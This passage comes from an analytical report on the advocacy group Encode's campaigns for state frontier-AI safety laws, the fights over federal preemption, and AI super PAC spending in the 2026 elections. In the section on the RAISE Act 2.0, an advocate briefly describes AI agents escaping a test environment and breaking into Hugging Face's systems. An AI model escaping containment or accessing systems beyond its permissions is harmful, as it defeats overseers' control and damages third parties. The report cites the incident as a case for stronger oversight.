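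OpenAI had its own reasons to want an Illinois law. Earlier in the session, it had supported a different bill, SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*). That bill would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. SB 315 did not include that protection, but it barred private citizens from suing under the act and offered companies a common rule across big states. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, wrote that lawmakers were pursuing a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists".

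Changed circumstances probably explain much of this. Revanur mentioned growing public anger about AI and the alarm that followed Anthropic's Mythos model. She also thought OpenAI had noticed that fighting every bill was not working, and that a super PAC she linked to the company had gained little by attacking Bores. On this reading, events and public opinion made regulation look likely, OpenAI decided to support a law it could accept, and its support made a nearly unanimous vote possible. Encode and its allies helped by having a modest, familiar proposal ready, which was useful work for a small group but far short of forcing the audits through.

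### Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee

Spreading laws among Democratic states is easier for Encode than spreading them to Republican ones. In 2026 it also backed bills in three Republican states, Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, again with the Secure AI Project. All three bills would have made AI companies publish safety plans. The fullest account is a critical Washington Examiner article, *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), which drew on public records.

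In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same lobbying firm within days of each other in early January. A Republican introduced the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act on 15 January, and by mid-March the groups had together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there, not counting staff time. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, in the same month that he introduced a bill it supported. Encode also commissioned a poll, which found broad support for the bill, and quoted the results in mass text messages urging voters to contact their representatives. In Tennessee, the two groups hired lobbyists, publicised another favourable poll and ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

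The records do not show that the donation caused Fiefia to introduce anything. Its timing looks bad, but advocacy groups usually give money to politicians who already agree with them. Polls commissioned by one side are also weak evidence, since their wording can produce much of the support. The Tennessee campaign is harder to reconcile with Encode's preference for letting established groups speak for themselves, because Tennesseans for AI Safety was the project of two organisations based in Washington and San Francisco.

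The Trump administration opposed all three efforts. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine listed only California, New York and Illinois as states with a comprehensive frontier-model law. Encode's website lists no wins from Utah, Nebraska or Tennessee.

In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim studied more than 700 state policies over seven decades. They found that states tended to copy their neighbours in the second half of the twentieth century, but that since 2000 political alignment has been the strongest predictor of which states adopt the same policies. AI safety laws seem to follow the more recent pattern. California, New York and Illinois share no borders, but all three have Democratic governors. Connecticut, another Democratic state, has also approved a bill with frontier-model rules and thresholds similar to Illinois's, according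 to IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line*. Republican states copy one another too. Governor Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" in Florida inspired a similar proposal in Louisiana, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, a critical account of how AI laws spread.

There are too few laws to confirm a statistical pattern, and party alone does not explain the votes. No Republican in the Illinois House voted against SB 315, and a Republican legislator in Michigan introduced a frontier-model bill in 2025. The president's hostility to state AI rules may matter more than the views of Republican legislators. Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus* that the White House has cited the danger of "woke" blue-state laws, including the RAISE Act, to argue for overriding state rules. If that is the main obstacle, Encode can expect more success in Democratic states and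 little in Republican ones until the White House drops its opposition.

### Encode's donors and the charge of partisanship

In this setting, a reputation as a left-wing group would hurt Encode, and the Washington Examiner argued that Encode deserves that reputation. In 2023 Revanur told Politico that most of Encode's money came from the liberal billionaire Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies, and the Examiner found that recent tax filings still showed grants from liberal donors. It added that several of Encode's staff had worked for Democrats or left-leaning groups. It also said that the Secure AI Project, which does not disclose its donors, is led by someone who worked at a foundation funded by Dustin Moskovitz, a major Democratic donor.

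Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, replied that Encode is non-partisan and works "across both parties". The Washington Examiner itself noted that Encode has promoted both Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Pete Buttigieg, a Democrat. Encode names some of its funders, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or "executives at top AI companies".

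This policy addresses the suspicion that a rival company pays for Encode's campaigns, although as worded it still allows money from investors in AI companies and from those companies' ordinary employees. It does not address the Washington Examiner's complaint about money from liberal foundations. The facts behind that complaint are mostly undisputed, but it is doubtful that they prove much. A bill that makes companies publish safety plans does not become more left-wing because of who paid its lobbyists. Still, Republican legislators have good reason to want to know who is behind a campaign named after their state, and Encode would do better to tell them before someone else does.

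### A patchwork, or one rule for everyone?

Developers' lawyers and free-market critics object that separate state laws multiply the cost of compliance. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned of an "emerging patchwork". A company that operates in all three states must deal with three agencies, two reporting deadlines, and different rules on audits and whistleblowers.

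For frontier models, the burden looks manageable. The full duties fall only on very large companies, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws "substantially harmonized". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three accept equivalent federal rules, though Illinois requires those rules to include audits at least as strict as its own.

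A different objection, however, becomes stronger as the laws become more alike. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Congress that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation" (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*). He argued that states can work as laboratories only if one or two large ones do not force their rules on everybody. Encode cannot answer this by pointing to the shared template, because its strategy was meant to spread California's rules. Its better reply is that Congress can pass a national law at any time, and that Illinois legislators chose their state's law almost unanimously.

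### Enforcement and the RAISE Act 2.0

So far there is little enforcement to judge. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect only on 1 January 2027. New York's oversight office, DIGIT, made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). California's law is already in force, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Cuéllar and others, 2026) treats implementation as a set of choices the state is still making. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well these laws work, because New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Illinois will publish its first anonymised summary by January 2029.

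New York's legislators are already trying to go further. At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, even if they have released nothing. They would have to report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated, and tell the state within 72 hours if a model's risk rose significantly. State-licensed examiners would check their safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT could limit the computing power a company uses for training or automated research if it found this necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

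Ben Snyder, Encode's director of state policy, welcomed the bill. He told StateScoop that every major frontier company had had incidents of models doing things they were not supposed to do. In one incident in July, a swarm of AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform. Snyder said the outside researchers who investigated had only a few days and limited access to company information, so he wants examiners who can challenge a company's claims.

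The bill clearly departs from Encode's method of turning companies' voluntary practices into law, since no company has volunteered to let a state ration its computing power. Hochul has also moved somewhat in this direction, saying in September that New York could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". But the legislature had also passed a strong bill in June 2025, and Hochul replaced it with California's.

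## How does Encode's coalition defend state laws in Washington?

Congress could undo most of Encode's work with a single law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can let states set stricter requirements, as the federal minimum wage law does, or prevent them from doing so. It can also block state laws without setting federal rules to replace them, as a proposed moratorium on enforcing state AI laws would have done in 2025.

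Encode is especially vulnerable to federal preemption because the California, New York and Illinois laws are so similar that one sentence in a federal bill could cancel all three. Encode says it is invested in "staving off preemption of state AI laws without a robust federal standard". That condition means Encode would give up state laws for a strong enough federal one.

### State laws as a bargaining position

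Revanur told 80,000 Hours that if talks in Congress fail, the opponents of preemption keep the state laws they already have. They therefore have no reason to accept a federal law that replaces those laws unless it is stronger, and each tougher state law means the federal one must be stronger still. If California had passed nothing, she thought, Congress might have decided that AI safety had no political momentum and written a weak framework, perhaps a voluntary one that ignored internal deployment. She wants a federal law to go beyond what California and Illinois require, and to give proper resources to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models.

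This argument is sound as long as the opponents can block a bill. A minority usually can, because most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to advance. But budget bills need only a simple majority, and the 2025 moratorium was part of one.

The opponents of preemption also have to stay together. A group that campaigns on children's use of chatbots has no particular stake in SB 53, and might reasonably accept a federal law that cancelled SB 53 but spared child-safety laws. Supporters of preemption have offered versions of that deal more than once. Each new state law also gives AI companies another reason to want preemption, so strengthening state standards makes attempts to override them more likely.

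### The case for one national rule

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led the House's work on frontier AI, argues that Congress must keep up with the technology "without undermining American innovation". In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he said that a national law would give developers "clear rules of the road". President Trump's executive order of December 2025 said that fifty different sets of rules are hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups, and that some states in effect regulate conduct outside their borders.

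The point about start-ups has little force against the frontier-model laws, whose main duties fall on a few very large companies, but it has more force against the many other AI bills in state legislatures. A better argument for national rules on catastrophic risk is that the danger crosses state lines, and that the federal government has the scientists and classified knowledge needed to test whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. Revanur accepts much of this, conceding that the states have less expertise and weaker security. Both sides say they want a national standard, but they disagree about whether states may go beyond it and who protects the public until it exists.

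Some companies keep both the state and federal routes open. Stan (2026) points out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs team, calls the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", while the company's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a political committee that wants Congress to override the states. The two approaches are compatible if a company mainly wants uniform rules that it can accept.

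### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a provision to their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. SB 53 had not yet passed, and the provision would have made it unenforceable from the start. On 21 May Encode co-led a letter from 77 organisations to congressional leaders with the family-media organisation Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance.

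The letter said the provision would block bills on sexualised AI companions, social media algorithms and whistleblowers, and would give AI companies "no rules, no accountability, and total control". Common Sense Media (2025) announced the letter without mentioning catastrophic risk. Adam Billen, then Encode's vice president of public policy, argued that technology companies knew they could stall Congress and now wanted to stop the states from acting as well.

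The House passed the bill the next day with the moratorium in it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, recast the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money to fit the rules for budget bills. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law to protect musicians from voice cloning, was one of the Republicans who objected. At the end of June, she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. She backed out of the deal about a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

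Blackburn's short-lived deal is the best available test of whether the coalition could split. It offered parents and performers much of what they wanted but nothing to people worried about frontier models. It collapsed because Blackburn concluded that the wording of its exemption would not protect children and artists. With a better-drafted exemption, the deal might have survived, and SB 53 would then have lost some of its most persuasive defenders.

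The size of the vote also makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because even Cruz voted to remove the provision once it was clearly going to fail. Encode was one of many opponents. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected several days before the 77 groups did, and 17 Republican governors followed in June. Their letters probably influenced Republican senators more than one from non-profits, and state officials had reason to defend their own powers without an advocacy group's prompting. Encode helped to organise the public campaign, but there is no good evidence that the moratorium would have survived without Encode's involvement.

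### The second attempt and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders, with Trump's encouragement, looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Attorneys general from both parties objected again, and the leaders gave up in early December.

Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States on that list could lose some of their broadband funding. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state AI rules but exempt child-safety laws, which again offered something only to the part of the coalition focused on child safety.

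An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move toward preemption since that month and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That is a little too strong, because an agency can override state law when Congress has given it that power. It is doubtful that any existing statute gives an agency that power over AI.

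Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that the main court fight has been over Colorado's AI law. Encode's three frontier-model laws still stand. But federal threats can deter state legislators even without a lawsuit. The White House opposed the bills that Encode backed in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, and Republican legislators have more reason than Californian Democrats to avoid conflict with a Republican president.

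### The federal drafts of 2026

In late May 2026, Revanur said supporters of preemption were too divided to produce a framework that would win over any important part of her coalition. On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

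That phrase closely describes the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would probably have spared many laws about how people use AI, such as rules for companion chatbots, though lawyers would have argued over which laws it covered. The draft would therefore have been worst for the coalition members who care most about frontier models.

The federal bill was also a more serious offer than the moratorium. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, while the bill Illinois legislators had just passed required them once a year from 2028. On audits, at least, the federal bill met Revanur's condition that a federal law be stronger than the state ones.

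House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates objected. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Industry groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner, which nevertheless called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. Because so many other groups opposed the draft, Encode's coalition can claim only part of the credit for stopping it.

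In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. The bill combined audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and its summary presented uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. This kind of delay helps Encode defend state laws but seriously hinders it when it wants Congress to pass something better.

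Senate negotiators then discussed a bargain much closer to the one Revanur had described. Their draft would have given developers a duty of care, requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. In return, the draft would have overridden state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from a Reuters report and named the negotiators as Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

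These duties went well beyond SB 53 and resembled parts of the vetoed SB 1047. A group that cared only about catastrophic risk might have gladly given up the state laws to get them, but one that relied on state rules for chatbots or voice cloning might have lost those rules, depending on how far the override reached. Nobody could check its reach because the negotiators had not published a text. They were also still arguing over who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators expected to introduce a bill within days, but by December other proposals had taken the lead.

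Encode also found that a company's support for a state law does not determine its position in Washington. Anthropic had supported both SB 53 and the Illinois audits, but in October Politico published a federal bill that the company was circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

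On 4 December 2026 Congress had three major proposals before it. None was law, and none would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
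- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

For Encode, this is better than the trade it said it would consider, because the federal rules would leave stronger state laws in place. The proposals are a long way from passage, though. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto a bill, and his administration has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws. Preemption could easily return as a condition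 of his signature.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. If a final version cancelled state laws on the day it passed, the public could have less protection during those months than it had before.

### Parents, performers and conservatives

Encode's coalition against preemption includes parents whose children died after using AI companions, conservatives who put the family first, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who fear voice cloning, and people worried about catastrophic risk. Revanur said many of them would not have found each other without active coordination. Billen runs monthly calls that, according to Revanur, engage "hundreds of allies", many more than the 77 groups that signed the 2025 letter. Encode shares this work with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another Washington advocacy group.

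Much of the work is building relationships. Revanur said that when an ally objects to a line in a bill, someone from Encode can call them, explain the reasoning and often persuade them, because the groups had been through three preemption fights together. This gives Encode influence over partners that have no AI policy lawyers. Encode also has a duty to tell these partners when a compromise serves its priorities better than theirs.

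Revanur's claim about coordination is most believable for the parents and performers, who had no obvious reason to meet AI safety researchers. It is less convincing for the governors and attorneys general, who have their own national associations. Senators such as Blackburn also had local reasons to act. Revanur considers coalition-building one of the main measures of what Encode changes that others would not, but she gave no example of a vote whose outcome depended on it.

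### Can the coalition agree on more than a common enemy?

Revanur admitted that it is much easier to unite people with different goals against a common enemy than behind a common proposal. The statements that accompanied the 2025 letter support her point. Coalition members agreed on what Congress should not do, but they had different goals. James Steyer of Common Sense Media wanted guardrails for children, Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance wanted AI that respects its users' agency, and Billen wanted states to keep their powers.

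Encode keeps firm internal limits on what it will support. The main example is free speech. When a partner asks Encode to back a child-safety bill, Calvin checks how it would affect rights under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Child safety and free speech can conflict because a law that limits what a chatbot may tell a teenager, or makes users prove their age, can also restrict lawful speech by adults.

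This suggests that Encode does not simply sign whatever its allies send. But Revanur did not name a bill that Encode had refused to support or had persuaded a partner to change, so outsiders cannot tell how often the limits make a difference. The limits also address only half of the worry, because refusing a partner's bad bill protects Encode's principles but does not produce a law that parents, singers and safety researchers all want.

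A federal bill could combine audits of frontier models with protections for children and for people's voices, so that each group in the coalition would lose something if it failed. Such a bill would also attract more opponents, and free-speech objections to its child-safety provisions could defeat the whole bill. So far, the coalition has shown it can help block a bad bill, which is easier than passing one because most bills in Congress fail anyway.

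### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Companies that want preemption can also try to influence who is elected to Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded Public First while he was president of Encode's partner ARI, but Encode does not run it.

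In May 2026 Revanur said that super PACs like Leading the Future looked "more and more like a paper tiger". She argued that money works best when voters agree with the spender or are not paying attention. She thought the cryptocurrency super PAC network Fairshake had done well in 2024 because few people vote on crypto. Several of Fairshake's strategists were now trying the same approach on AI, which the public increasingly disliked. She added that the attacks had brought some of Leading the Future's targets name recognition and donations, and that politicians much more hostile to the AI industry would follow.

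Her prediction had its first big test a month later, in a crowded Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act with Gounardes, came second. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future had defeated Bores, its most prominent target, which counts against calling it a paper tiger. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain a friendly vote. Bores's allies had outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, so the race supports Revanur's general point that money cannot simply buy elections, although she would not have wanted this result. His defeat did not deter members of New York's legislature from introducing the much tougher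 RAISE Act 2.0 four months later.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The competitive race it spent the most on was for the Senate in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million, by Stan's count, on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties.

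The most quoted totals make the defeat look bigger than it was. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million spent on the losing side of the competitive races called by the next morning, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in one Ohio Senate race. The Ohio loss also weakens Revanur's explanation, because if money succeeds on issues that voters ignore, crypto's largest investment should have been more likely to succeed than AI's.

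A strong year for Democrats explains more of the results. They won control of Congress, and in the closest races most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Public First spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of an Alabama Republican who lost in November. It did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who lost his seat. Voters were certainly unhappy about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought that this anger had helped Democrats. Revanur was right that Leading the Future's money would buy little, but the evidence that it left the industry worse off than spending nothing is much weaker.

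Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won his race for Congress in San Francisco, as CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* reported. His victory is weak evidence about super PACs, because his opponent, Connie Chan, was also on the city's political left and had Pelosi's endorsement, and White's list of competitive races with industry money does not include theirs. The win matters more because Wiener will replace Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047, and from January can vote on any bill that would override California's law.
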